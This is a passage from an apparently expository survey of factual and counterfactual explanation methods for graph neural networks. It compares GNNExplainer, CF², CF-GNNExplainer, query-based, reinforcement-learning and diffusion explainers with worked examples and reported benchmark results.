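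Amgoud and Cooper also analyse how hard counterfactuals are to compute when the classifier is a known logical formula over on/off features. Checking that a proposed change alters the class takes one evaluation of the formula, but checking that no smaller change would do so is co-NP-complete, so no known method avoids something close to exhaustive search in the worst case. The second check should also be much harder than the first for GNNs. With 240 edges around an account, confirming by brute force that a four-deletion counterfactual is the smallest means running the model on every graph with one, two or three deletions, about 2.3 million in total. In practice, explainers return the smallest counterfactual they happen to find. CF-GNNExplainer, for instance, runs for a set number of steps and keeps the closest one it finds.

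## How it differs from a factual explanation

The first general method for explaining GNN predictions, GNNExplainer, did not produce counterfactuals. Ying and colleagues designed it to find a part of the input graph that is enough, on its own, for the target model to make the same prediction. Researchers call such a part a factual explanation. Kosan and colleagues define it as the smallest subgraph that keeps the prediction:

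$$G_S\in\arg\min_{G'\subseteq G}|E(G')|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Phi(G')=\Phi(G),$$

where $|E(G')|$ is the number of edges in $G'$. This resembles the definition of a counterfactual graph with $\neq$ replaced by $=$, but "smallest" also changes its meaning. A factual explanation is small if it keeps few edges, and a counterfactual explanation is small if it changes few. For the holder of account U, the first answers "what was enough for this label?" and the second answers "what would have to differ for another label?".

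### How GNNExplainer works

GNNExplainer looks for the subgraph $G_S$, with features $X_S$, that has the highest mutual information with the model's prediction $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S}\;MI\big(Y,(G_S,X_S)\big)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid G=G_S,X=X_S).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With two labels, it is 0 bits when the model gives one label probability 1, and 1 bit when it gives each label probability 1/2. The trained model is fixed, so $H(Y)$ is constant, and the best subgraph is the one that leaves the prediction least uncertain.

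Suppose U's score is the model's probability that U is suspicious. The probability is 0.6 on the whole graph, and the entropy is 0.97 bits. If U keeps only its three flagged contacts, the probability rises to 0.75 and the entropy falls to 0.81 bits. If U keeps no contacts, both are 0, because the model is certain that U is *not* suspicious. Taken literally, the objective therefore selects the empty subgraph, which supports the opposite label. Ying and colleagues also give a version for users who ask why the model predicted a particular label. It minimises $-\log P_\Phi(\hat y\mid G_S,X_S)$, where $\hat y$ is the original prediction, so its value is lowest when the model is most certain of that label. For U, this version selects the three flagged contacts.

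Checking every subgraph would take too long, so GNNExplainer gives each edge a strength between 0 and 1. It stores these strengths in a mask, a matrix the same shape as $A$, and multiplies $A$ by the mask entry by entry. An edge with strength 0.5 passes on half of its message. GNNExplainer then adjusts the strengths by gradient descent, with one penalty on their total and another on values far from both 0 and 1, and drops the weak edges. The mathematical argument for this shortcut assumes that the objective is convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest region), which is false for neural networks. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the method often finds good explanations anyway.

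GNNExplainer uses a second mask to select features. It replaces unselected features with values drawn from the data rather than with 0, because 0 can be informative. For example, contact d's flag is already 0, so setting it to 0 would change nothing, even though a clean contact lowers U's score. The feature mask covers a whole column of $X$ at once, so on the payment platform it could keep or discard everybody's flag but not V's flag alone.

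The user has to set the maximum size of the explanation. Ying and colleagues allowed ten edges for molecules and Reddit discussions. For artificial graphs, where they had planted the motif that determined the labels, they used the motif's true size. On U, a limit of one edge yields one flagged contact, a limit of two yields two, and any higher limit yields three. Someone given one of these answers can't tell whether its size comes from the model or from the limit.

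With a limit of one edge, the contacts a, b and c are equally good answers, and real graphs also have ties and near-ties. Kosan and colleagues ran GNNExplainer repeatedly on the same model from different random starting points. They measured the similarity of two explanations as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either. This similarity was about 0.47 on molecules labelled for mutagenicity and only 0.18 on a set of film-collaboration graphs. The quality of the explanations hardly varied, so Kosan and colleagues conclude that many different explanations are about equally good.

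Ying and colleagues use "counterfactual explanation" for a node or edge whose removal strongly decreases the probability of the prediction. The stricter definition requires the prediction itself to change, which deleting U's edge to a doesn't achieve. Ying and colleagues also suggest that substituting a desired label for $\hat y$ would show how to obtain that label. But the size penalty would then work in the wrong direction, because it favours keeping few edges, which means deleting many. On U, it would delete all four contacts when deleting two is enough. *RACE* (2026) classes GNNExplainer as factual and unable to answer counterfactual queries.

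### Keeping edges and deleting them

A set of U's edges passes the factual test if the model still classifies U as suspicious after keeping only those edges, and it passes the counterfactual test if deleting them makes the model stop classifying U as suspicious.

| Edges from U to | Score if U keeps only these | Score if U loses these | Factual test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 2/4 | pass | fail |
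| d | 0 | 3/4 | fail | fail |
| a and b | 2/3 | 1/3 | pass | pass |
| a, b and c | 3/4 | 0 | pass | pass |
| a, b, c and d | 3/5 | 0 | pass | pass |

The edge to a is sufficient for U's label, but deleting it doesn't remove the label because U is still connected to b and c. A set of edges passes the counterfactual test only if the graph that remains after deleting it fails the factual test. The smallest factual explanation for U is one edge and the smallest counterfactual is two, and they need not overlap. One explainer could correctly return the edge to a as a factual explanation, and another could correctly return the edges to b and c as a counterfactual.

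In other cases the counterfactual is the smaller of the two. Suppose a model labels a node by whether it lies on a ring of six edges. The smallest factual explanation is all six edges, but the smallest counterfactual is one edge, because deleting any of them breaks the ring. The same is true whenever a label needs all its parts together. When several causes can each produce the label alone, as U's flagged contacts can, the factual explanation is smaller because it needs only one of them, while changing the label means removing several.

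Testing edges does not explain why account V is labeled suspicious. V keeps that label even with no edges, so the empty set is already a sufficient explanation, and no set of edges passes the counterfactual test. V's own flag explains the label and passes both tests, because keeping only the flag preserves the label and clearing only the flag removes it.

### Requiring both: CF²

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, proposed an explainer called CF² that looks for a set of edges and features that passes both tests. It uses an edge mask $M$ and a feature mask $F$, whose entries are 1 for the parts in the explanation and 0 for the rest. Unlike GNNExplainer's, this feature mask has a separate entry for each node, so it could single out V's flag. The two conditions are

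$$\arg\max_{c}P_\Phi(c\mid A\odot M,\;X\odot F)=\hat y,$$

$$\arg\max_{c}P_\Phi(c\mid A-A\odot M,\;X-X\odot F)\neq\hat y,$$

where $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The first says that the explanation alone gives the original label $\hat y$, and the second that the graph without the explanation gives a different one.

As in GNNExplainer, the masks hold fractions during the search so that gradient descent can adjust them. CF² minimises

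$$\|M\|_1+\|F\|_1+\lambda\big(\alpha L_f+(1-\alpha)L_c\big).$$

The first two terms sum the mask entries, which penalises large explanations. $L_f$ is the penalty for failing the factual test and $L_c$ the penalty for failing the counterfactual test. Each penalty reaches zero only when the right label's probability exceeds that of every other label by at least 0.5. The parameter $\lambda$ weights the tests against size, and $\alpha$ weights the factual test against the counterfactual one. Tan and colleagues use $\alpha=0.6$.

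The user doesn't choose the explanation's size, but $\lambda$ influences it. For U, with each edge either in or out of the explanation and counted once, the objective is lowest for an empty explanation when $\lambda$ is below about 1.5. From there up to 3, it is lowest for one flagged contact, which isn't a counterfactual. Between 3 and 6 it is lowest for two flagged contacts, and above 6 for all three, because only three give the full margin. Tan and colleagues set $\lambda$ between 20 and 1,000, depending on the dataset. On U those values would give three contacts, one more than the smallest counterfactual.

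Tan and colleagues illustrate CF² with a molecule that a model predicts to be mutagenic. The known cause is nitrobenzene, a carbon ring with a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms) attached. The factual explanation contains the nitrobenzene but also extra edges from other carbon rings, since including them doesn't change the prediction. The counterfactual explanation contains only three edges. Removing them breaks up the nitrobenzene and changes the prediction, but they aren't enough to identify the whole structure. The CF² explanation is exactly the nitrobenzene.

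To measure this over a whole dataset, Tan and colleagues use two quantities named after concepts in causal inference. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share of inputs whose explanation passes the factual test. The probability of necessity (PN) is the share whose explanation passes the counterfactual test, which makes it the validity, or flip rate, of deleting the explanation. They also compared the explanations with the nitrobenzene edges directly. These are the results on Mutag₀, a set of 2,301 molecules:

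| Explainer | PN | PS | Average number of edges | Share of nitrobenzene edges found | Share of explanation that is nitrobenzene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 71.8% | 97.4% | 15.0 (set by user) | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 96.3% | 7.5% | 7.7 | 39.5% | 66.1% |
| CF² | 97.4% | 100% | 15.0 | 88.6% | 65.3% |

The factual method scores high on sufficiency and the counterfactual method high on necessity, as the nitrobenzene example suggests, and CF² scores high on both. But about a third of the edges in a typical CF² explanation lie outside the nitrobenzene, so it is less tidy than the illustration. The comparison also favours CF² because PS and PN measure the two conditions it optimises. PS tends to favour larger explanations too. Tan and colleagues point out that the whole graph always has a PS of 100 per cent, so a method that returns eight edges is at a disadvantage to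 one that returns fifteen.

The choice of molecules matters too. Tan and colleagues started with the 4,337 molecules usually used for this task and kept only mutagenic ones that contain nitrobenzene and non-mutagenic ones that don't. This excluded 1,953 mutagenic molecules, about four-fifths of all the mutagenic ones. In the resulting dataset, Mutag₀, nitrobenzene determines the label perfectly, which gives a clear standard for judging explanations but is unlike most chemistry. They filtered the molecules because earlier work had used a doubtful standard. Ying and colleagues counted it as a success that GNNExplainer highlighted amino groups (NH₂) as well as nitro groups. According to Tan and colleagues, amino groups need activation by liver enzymes to become fully mutagenic, and the experiments behind the dataset didn't include those enzymes.

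The methods differ much less on some other datasets, such as CiteSeer. This is a network of scientific papers linked by citations, and the model predicts each paper's topic. CF-GNNExplainer reached a PS of 82 per cent with fewer than three edges, against 90 per cent for GNNExplainer with five. PN was between 67 and 71 per cent for these two methods and CF², so deleting the chosen citations left the predicted topic unchanged for nearly a third of the papers. A likely reason is that many papers, like V, can be labelled from their own words alone.

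PS and PN are useful because most datasets have no known correct explanation. On the three datasets that do, Tan and colleagues ranked four explainers twice, once by a combination of PS and PN and once by how well they recovered the known motif, and the two rankings matched each time. That is encouraging, but in all three datasets a planted or filtered motif determines the label. Where several patterns can each produce a label, an explanation might pass both tests without including everything the model responds to.

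Tan and colleagues measure necessity and sufficiency separately, each as a share of inputs. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) follows causal inference more closely, using a single probability that an explanation is both necessary and sufficient. This probability generally can't be calculated exactly from the data, so the paper's method, NSEG, maximises a lower bound on it. The bound equals the true value if the explanation's presence never makes the outcome less likely (monotonicity).

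### What happens without the factual half

Kosan and colleagues compared CF² with CF-GNNExplainer on three artificial node-classification datasets, setting $\alpha$ to 0 to turn off CF²'s factual term. This should make CF² a better counterfactual explainer, but CF-GNNExplainer did better overall. On Tree-Cycles, where the motif is a ring attached to a tree, CF² failed to change 76 per cent of predictions and CF-GNNExplainer 50 per cent. On Tree-Grid, where the motif is a 3×3 grid, the figures were 99 and 9 per cent. CF² failed less often only on BA-Shapes, which has small house-shaped motifs in a denser graph. It failed on 25 per cent there, compared with 37 per cent for CF-GNNExplainer, but it removed about four edges per node while CF-GNNExplainer removed between one and two.

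Kosan and colleagues attribute this to the size penalty. The weight $\alpha$ affects only the two test terms, so if the size terms dominate the objective, shifting weight between the tests has little effect. On U, lowering $\alpha$ can make the result worse. With $\lambda=3.5$ and $\alpha=0.6$, the best explanation is two flagged contacts, which is a valid counterfactual. With $\alpha=0$, the best explanation is empty, because the factual term provided most of the incentive to include anything. The size penalty explains CF²'s failures to find counterfactuals better than it explains the sizes of those it found. When CF² did find a counterfactual on these datasets, it removed three to five times as many edges as CF-GNNExplainer, which is odd if its size penalty is too strong.

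De Sanctis and colleagues found much less difference between the two explainers. On 14 of their 18 datasets, CF² and CF-GNNExplainer changed exactly the same share of predictions. On MUTAG, a small set of molecules that was one of the exceptions, CF² changed none and CF-GNNExplainer changed 10 per cent. Adding a factual condition therefore seems to affect which edges an explanation contains more than whether the explainer finds a counterfactual.

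### Deleting a factual explanation

Deleting an existing explainer's factual explanation from the graph does not always produce a counterfactual. It fails for U, for example, when the explanation is the edge to a. Lucic and colleagues tested this approach by giving GNNExplainer the true size of the motif and then deleting the edges it selected. The prediction stayed the same for 55 per cent of nodes on Tree-Cycles, 35 per cent on Tree-Grid and 82 per cent on BA-Shapes. CF-GNNExplainer left far fewer predictions unchanged while removing fewer than three edges on average.

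Counterfactuals did exist for these failures, because Lucic and colleagues eventually changed every prediction by repeatedly deleting edges at random for each node, though on BA-Shapes this took about 500 deletions per node. They accept that the comparison is hard on GNNExplainer, which was never meant for this task. It failed partly because it often selected the wrong edges. On BA-Shapes, only 24 per cent of its edges or explanations counted as correct, meaning that the deleted edges lay inside the motif.

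The shortcut did better in tests by Tan and colleagues. Their PN for GNNExplainer, which measures the same thing, was 100 per cent on Tree-Cycles and 72 per cent on BA-Shapes, compared with 45 and 18 per cent in Lucic and colleagues' experiments. Each group trained its own models, so how well the shortcut works seems to depend heavily on the model and the test set-up. Kosan and colleagues tested several factual explainers and found that deleting their explanations seldom changed the prediction, though deleting larger ones changed it more often.

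Even when the shortcut of deleting a factual explanation changes the prediction, it usually deletes too many edges. Prado-Romero and colleagues point out that the result is not guaranteed to be minimal, because the method chose the edges for a different purpose. Deleting GNNExplainer's three-contact explanation clears U with three edits instead of two. With a ring of six edges, the shortcut deletes all six when deleting one would be enough.

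A factual explanation can still be a good place to start the search. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) begins with a subgraph from SubgraphX, a factual explainer that scores candidate subgraphs by their average contribution to the prediction. It then deletes some, all or none of that subgraph's edges. This step only has to lower the model's confidence in the original label, since the method can also add edges. The method tries deletions only within this small subgraph, which reduces the search, but the subgraph may be too small. If the factual explanation for U is just the edge to a, no deletion inside it clears U, and the method has to rely on additions.

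### What "necessary" and "sufficient" refer to

Papers describe counterfactual explanations as necessary and factual ones as sufficient, but some call a counterfactual sufficient. Both terms can describe the same counterfactual because "necessary" refers to the edges and the original label, while "sufficient" refers to deleting those edges and the new label. U's edges to a and b are necessary for the label "suspicious" in the sense that deleting both removes that label. Deleting both edges is sufficient for the label "not suspicious".

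*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) formally connects counterfactual explanations to necessity and sufficiency for classifiers in general. It defines a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change that is sufficient, with high enough probability, for the other outcome. It also shows that necessity as Judea Pearl defines it in causal inference amounts to "sufficiency of the negated factor for the alternative outcome". Tan and colleagues' PN follows the same idea, where negating a factor means deleting it from the graph.

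Neither a nor b is individually necessary for U's label, since U stays suspicious after losing just one of them. If the rest of U's contacts stay the same, U remains suspicious only if it keeps at least one of the two. An explanation that lists both edges as "necessary" could lead the holder to think that cutting off either one alone would help.

Watson and colleagues also define a different probability of necessity, the share of all cases with the outcome in which the factor is present:

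$$PN(c,y)=P\big(c(z)=1\mid f(z)=y\big).$$

Here $c(z)=1$ means that the factor $c$ is present in case $z$, and $f(z)=y$ means that the model gives outcome $y$. On the payment platform, this measure would be the share of suspicious accounts that have dealt with both a and b. That share might be tiny, and it excludes V, which has only one flagged contact. So the same pair of edges can be perfectly necessary by Tan and colleagues' measure, which covers only U, and almost irrelevant by this one, which covers the whole platform. A "PN" figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

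### When each kind serves better

A factual explanation is more useful for checking what pattern a model has learned. A chemist who knows that nitrobenzene causes mutations wants to see the whole group in the explanation. On Mutag₀, GNNExplainer found 85 per cent of the group's edges, while CF-GNNExplainer found 39 per cent. A counterfactual explanation consisting of a few bonds would show that the model depends on that part of the molecule, but the chemist would have to work out the rest of the pattern. CF² is also a reasonable choice, because its explanations must include enough of the pattern to reproduce the prediction.

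A counterfactual explanation is more useful to somebody who wants a different outcome. If the platform tells the holder of U that dealing with a was enough for the label, they would naturally stop dealing with a, which wouldn't help. The counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would help, which is dropping both a and b. But it omits c, which raised U's score by exactly as much as a and b did. *Counterfactual Explanations for Hypergraph Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same distinction for hypergraphs, in which one edge can join more than two nodes. Factual explainers look for a compact part that preserves the decision, while the counterfactual explainer looks for minimal interventions that change it.

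Counterfactuals are also more informative when a label depends on something being absent. Account d has no flag and has dealt only with U, which has no flag either, so d scores 0 and the model doesn't consider it suspicious. The factual explanation is empty because d would score 0 even with no contacts. A counterfactual explainer that can add edges shows that the model would have considered d suspicious if d had also dealt with two flagged accounts.

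## How counterfactual graphs are found

Account U has four edges, so an explainer can try all 15 ways of deleting one or more of them. Trying every graph is infeasible for larger inputs. A graph with $n$ nodes has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of nodes, and each pair is either joined or not, which gives $2^{n(n-1)/2}$ possible graphs. For 25 nodes, that is 300 pairs and $2^{300}$ graphs, or about $2\times10^{90}$. Fewer graphs lie near the input, but their number grows quickly with each edit, from 300 at one edit to 44,850 at two, 4.5 million at three, 331 million at four and 20 billion at five. At a thousand predictions a second, checking every graph within five edits would take more than seven months.

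Abrate and Bonchi (2021), in *Counterfactual Graphs for Explainable Classification of Brain Networks*, argue from this count that no fast algorithm can find the closest counterfactual exactly if the explainer knows nothing about the target model. They don't prove this as a theorem, but the reason is simple. A model might give one label to a single graph and the other label to all the rest, and querying the other graphs would then give no hint of where that graph is.

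The formal hardness results are for related problems. Amgoud and Cooper's result covers checking that a counterfactual is minimal when the classifier is a logical formula. *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (Huang, Kosan and colleagues, 2022) proves that it is NP-hard to choose a few counterfactual graphs that serve many inputs at once. Neither result shows how hard it is to explain one prediction of a trained GNN, whose outputs on nearby graphs usually give hints that help guide the search.

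The other difficulty is that edits are discrete. An explainer for tabular data can raise an income by a pound and see whether the score changes, but an edge is either present or absent. Explainers handle this by giving edges fractional weights during the search, by trying edits and querying the model, or by training a second model to propose graphs.

### Gradient search over a mask: CF-GNNExplainer

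CF-GNNExplainer explains predictions about single nodes and can only delete edges. Lucic and colleagues start from $A_v$, the adjacency matrix of the part of the graph that can affect node $v$, and multiply it entry by entry by a mask $P$ of 0s and 1s:

$$\bar A_v=P\odot A_v .$$

A 0 in the mask deletes an edge. Because a 0 or 1 can't change gradually, the explainer stores a matrix of real numbers, $\hat P$, and computes the mask from it. It passes each number through the sigmoid function $\sigma$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and rounds the result to 1 if it is at least 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. The GNN's weights stay fixed. The mask leaves out the node's link to itself, so the node always keeps its own features.

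The search minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb 1[\Phi(\bar v)=\Phi(v)]\cdot\big(-\log p\big)+\beta\,d(v,\bar v).$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the original label after the edits, and $d$ is the number of deleted edges. The indicator $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is 1 while the label is unchanged and 0 once it has changed. The first term therefore pushes $p$ down until the label flips and then switches off. The second term penalises deletions, with a weight $\beta$. The algorithm runs as follows:

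1. Set every entry of $\hat P$ to 1. Since $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, the mask keeps every edge.
2. Compute the mask, delete the edges it marks and run the target model on the result.
3. If the label has changed, compare this graph with the best counterfactual so far and keep the one with fewer deletions.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $\hat P$ and adjust $\hat P$ accordingly.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, and return the best counterfactual, if there is one.

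Lucic and colleagues found the most counterfactuals with 500 rounds and $\beta=0.5$. The amount of computation grows with the number of rounds and the square of the number of nodes in the neighbourhood.

The averaging model shows how this procedure can return a counterfactual that is larger than necessary. Here U's score serves as the model's probability that U is suspicious. The flagged contacts a, b and c are interchangeable, so their entries in $\hat P$ start equal and receive equal gradients. With $\beta=0.5$, the penalty on deletions outweighs the first term, and no edge is deleted. With $\beta=0.1$, the other value that Lucic and colleagues tried, the three entries cross the threshold in the same round, so the explainer goes from no deletions to three without testing two. XPlore, an explainer by De Sanctis and colleagues, adds a little random noise to the starting values to break such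 ties. Exact ties should be rare in real graphs, where neighbours differ.

### How well it worked

Lucic and colleagues tested CF-GNNExplainer on three artificial datasets: Tree-Cycles, Tree-Grid and BA-Shapes. The target model was a three-layer graph convolutional network that predicted whether each node belonged to a motif and, on BA-Shapes, the node's position in the motif.

| | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grid | BA-Shapes |
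|---|---|---|---|
| Average edges in a node's neighbourhood | 19 | 34 | 1,106 |
| Predictions left unchanged | 21% | 7% | 39% |
| Average edges deleted | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Accuracy on motif nodes | 94% | 96% | 96% |
| Accuracy of random deletion | 63% | 77% | 17% |

An explanation counts as accurate if every edge it deletes lies inside the motif, even if it deletes only one. Random deletion scores 77 per cent on Tree-Grid, where most edges near a motif node must belong to the motif, so a score of 96 per cent is a modest improvement. The same score is much more impressive on BA-Shapes, where a motif has 6 edges and the neighbourhood has more than a thousand.

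Random deletion eventually flipped every prediction that the gradient search left unchanged, so the search missed counterfactuals that existed. On BA-Shapes, even the crude method of deleting all of a node's own edges left only 21 per cent of predictions unchanged, though it took about 11 deletions per node. Failure to find a counterfactual can therefore reflect the limits of gradient search as well as the limits of deletion.

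### Does the loss ask for the wrong graph?

Prado-Romero and colleagues object that CF-GNNExplainer's loss can be minimized by leaving the input graph unchanged. They rewrite its first term as the distance between the predictions for the original and modified graphs, counted only while the label stays the same. If the graph is unchanged, this distance and the number of deletions are both zero, so the loss is at its minimum even though no counterfactual has been found.

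The loss as Lucic and colleagues print it has a more serious version of this problem. While the label is unchanged, the first term is $\log p$, which is negative. Once the label flips, the first term is zero and the loss is $\beta$ times the number of deletions, which is positive. Every counterfactual therefore has a higher loss than the unchanged graph. For U, the unchanged graph has a loss of $\log 0.6=-0.51$, and deleting two flagged contacts gives a loss of $2\beta$.

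The objection doesn't apply to the algorithm because it doesn't return the graph with the lowest loss. Step 3 records a graph only if the target model has given it a different label, so the explainer returns a true counterfactual or nothing. The loss only guides the search. Before a flip, it pushes the mask towards the decision boundary. After a flip, it favours restoring deleted edges, so the explainer may find a smaller counterfactual. But the loss doesn't guarantee that the search will reach the boundary. The objection doesn't arise at all for explainers that make the flip a condition of the search, as Abrate and Bonchi do.

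### Letting the mask add edges

Multiplying the adjacency matrix by a mask can't add an edge, because a missing edge's entry is 0 and stays 0 when multiplied. De Sanctis and colleagues point out that the gradient for a missing edge is also 0, because the derivative of $A_{ij}P_{ij}$ with respect to $P_{ij}$ is $A_{ij}$. The search therefore has no gradient to follow toward adding an edge, even when adding it would immediately flip the prediction.

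XPlore swaps the two matrices. The adjustable matrix starts as a copy of $A$, and the fixed matrix is all 1s, so every pair of nodes gets a gradient. A second adjustable matrix multiplies the node features. The user can choose whether features may only be switched off or may take any value, and can favour or discourage particular edges in advance.

XPlore's published algorithm starts each missing edge at 0, and $\sigma(0)$ is exactly the threshold of 0.5. If implemented as written, it would let random noise switch on about half of all missing edges in the first round, unless the user's weights push them down. The code may handle this differently, but otherwise this would help explain why XPlore tends to make many edits.

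### Search by queries alone

Abrate and Bonchi's method uses only the target model's predicted class for each graph submitted. They developed it for brain networks, in which the nodes are brain regions and an edge joins two regions whose activity rises and falls together. Everyone's network has the same nodes, so the distance between two networks is the number of edges that appear in one but not the other. In one example, removing one edge and adding another changed a patient's predicted class from autism spectrum disorder to typically developed.

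The search has two phases. In the first, the explainer edits the input graph at random until the model's predicted class changes. At each step it chooses with equal probability whether to add or delete an edge, picks the edge at random and queries the model. Choosing at random among all pairs of regions would nearly always add an edge, because most pairs aren't joined. The second phase moves back towards the input by undoing some of the edits. If the class stays changed, the explainer keeps the smaller counterfactual and undoes one more edit on the next try. If the original class returns, it undoes one fewer. Once it is undoing single edits, it stops considering any edit that can't be undone without restoring the original class. The search ends when there are no edits left to try or the explainer reaches its query limit.

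If the explainer can edit only U's own edges, the first phase might delete a, d, b and c in that order, with U staying suspicious until the last deletion. The second phase restores d, and U stays clear. Restoring a and b together makes U suspicious again, but restoring a alone does not, which leaves b and c deleted. Restoring b and c together fails, and so does restoring either one alone. The explainer stops after ten queries with a counterfactual of two edits, the fewest possible. In general, if the explainer doesn't run out of queries, no single edit in its result can be undone without losing the counterfactual, but a quite different set of edits might be smaller.

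Abrate and Bonchi also describe a version for explainers that have a set of example networks. Each edge in the input gets a weight equal to the number of examples in the input's predicted class that contain it, minus the number in the other class that do. For missing edges, the subtraction is reversed. The first phase is more likely to change edges with high weights. If 40 patients and 10 healthy people have a particular edge, the explainer is much more likely to delete it from a patient's network than an edge equally common in both groups. Both versions found good counterfactuals, and the version with examples needed fewer queries. Abrate and Bonchi also tested their methods on a transparent classifier whose closest counterfactuals they could calculate, and the results were very close to optimal.

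A list of scattered edges can be hard for a neuroscientist to interpret. *Counterfactual Explanations for Graph Classification Through the Lenses of Density* (2023) extends the approach to search over triangles or cliques (groups of regions that are all connected to each other) instead of single edges.

Random edits would make most molecules invalid, because atoms can form only a limited number of bonds. MMACE, which Prado-Romero and colleagues call MACCS, avoids this by writing the molecule in SELFIES, a text notation in which any string of symbols stands for a valid molecule, and then inserting, deleting and replacing symbols at random. It queries the target model on each resulting molecule and keeps those with a different prediction. It then clusters these molecules and returns the one in each cluster with the highest Tanimoto similarity to the original, so the user gets several different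 counterfactuals. MMACE works with any model that accepts molecules, but it can't explain predictions on other kinds of graphs.

### Reinforcement learning

MEG also edits molecules, but it learns which edits to try. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions and receives a numerical reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to increase the reward. MEG's agent adds or removes atoms and bonds, choosing only among actions that leave a valid molecule. Prado-Romero and colleagues write its objective as

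$$\max_{G'}\ \alpha\,D\big(\Phi(G),\Phi(G')\big)+(1-\alpha)\,S(G,G'),$$

where $D$ measures how far the prediction has moved and $S$ how similar the two molecules are. The reward is just a number, so nobody needs to compute how it varies with a fractional bond. The same objective works when the model predicts a quantity such as solubility.

MEG has to train a new agent for every molecule it explains. It also measures similarity partly with the target model's internal vectors, so a chemist who can only query the model can't use it as designed. InduCE, which applies reinforcement learning to node classification, instead trains one policy for adding and deleting edges and can apply it to inputs it hasn't seen.

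### Learned generators

A generative model learns what graphs from some domain look like and can then produce new ones. CLEAR uses a variational autoencoder, in which one neural network compresses a graph into a short vector and a second turns such a vector back into a graph. CLEAR also gives the second network the desired class, so that it produces a similar graph with a different label. This network outputs a probability for every possible edge, and CLEAR samples the edges from these probabilities. CLEAR can add edges and change features, but it doesn't assign bond types. According to *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, CLEAR also needs a causal model of the data, which often isn't available.

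Later explainers use diffusion, a technique best known from image generators. Training adds random noise to real examples in many small steps and teaches a neural network to recover the originals. For graphs, the noise randomly adds and removes edges.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *D4Explainer*, train the recovering network for two purposes at once. One term of the loss rewards it for rebuilding the original graph from a noisy version. The other is

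$$\mathcal L_{cf}=-\,\mathbb E\,\log\big(1-p(\tilde G)\big),$$

where $p(\tilde G)$ is the probability that the target model gives to the original label after seeing the rebuilt graph $\tilde G$. This term is small only when the target model no longer believes in that label. The network therefore learns to restore most of the graph and to get wrong whatever the label depends on. Because the noise is random, it can produce several counterfactuals for the same input. Chen and colleagues show cases in which D4Explainer adds edges to turn one class's motif into another's, where a deletion-only explainer could only break the motif up.

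D4Explainer calculates its second term by running the target model on every rebuilt graph, and training the network requires gradients through the target model. It does not change atom or bond types, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may not scale to large graphs. In *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable*, Bechtoldt and Bender (2026) point out that D4Explainer checks whether the label has flipped while the edges still have fractional weights, so rounding those weights may restore the original label.

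### Replaying the noise: GDCE-I

Bechtoldt and Bender's explainer, GDCE-I, first trains a diffusion model on molecules or other graphs from the domain, each labelled with the target model's prediction. The diffusion model learns what graphs with each label look like, including their edges, atom types and bond types. GDCE-I doesn't need the target model's gradients at any stage.

Asking this model for a graph of the other class would give a plausible graph that had nothing to do with the input. To stay close to the input, GDCE-I uses the fact that a random choice has two ingredients, the probabilities and the luck of the draw. The Gumbel-Max trick makes this separation exact. To choose among options with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$, a program draws a random number $g_k$ for each option from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and picks the option with the largest value of

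$$\log p_k+g_k .$$

Each option then wins with exactly its own probability, and the numbers $g_k$ contain all the randomness.

GDCE-I adds noise to the input graph step by step and stores every intermediate version. It then goes backwards through these versions. At each step, the diffusion model gives probabilities for every atom and bond under the original label, and GDCE-I constructs random numbers $g_k$ that make the sampled atoms and bonds match the stored version. Replaying these numbers under the original label therefore reproduces the input graph. To get a counterfactual, GDCE-I replays the same numbers with the model's probabilities for the other label.

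Suppose that at one step the model gives a bond a probability of 0.8 under the original label and its absence 0.2, and that the recorded numbers are 0.3 for the bond and 0.9 for its absence. The sums are $\log 0.8+0.3=0.08$ and $\log 0.2+0.9=-0.71$, so the bond stays because its sum is larger. If the probabilities under the new label are 0.7 and 0.3, the sums are −0.06 and −0.30, and the bond still stays. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, the sums are −0.21 and −0.02, and the bond disappears. A part of the graph changes only if the new label shifts its probabilities enough to change which sum is larger.

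GDCE-I also limits how far back it goes. It first replays from a lightly noised version of the input. If the target model's label doesn't change, it tries again from progressively noisier versions and returns the first graph that changes the label.

On molecules labelled for mutagenicity, GDCE-I changed 97 per cent of predictions. It added or removed about a third as many bonds as the original molecules had and replaced about a tenth of the atoms, so its edits are far larger than the two-edge deletions of CF-GNNExplainer. Bechtoldt and Bender also tested whether the recorded noise matters, by running the same diffusion model from the same lightly noised graphs with fresh random numbers. This simpler version changed every prediction, altered about as many bonds and replaced slightly fewer atoms. A second, independently trained model agreed slightly more often that the new graph belonged to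 the other class when the recorded noise was replayed (91 against 88 per cent), but the spread between runs was about as large as the difference. The gradual increase in noise, which both versions share, seems to be the main reason the edits stay small.

### Taking candidates from attacks

Explaining a prediction for a single node in a large network is a different problem because nearly every possible edit adds an edge. *ATEX-CF* narrows the choice with a method from research on adversarial attacks, which try to make a GNN misclassify a node by changing as few edges as possible. These attacks mostly add edges, and researchers have found efficient ways to identify the most damaging additions.

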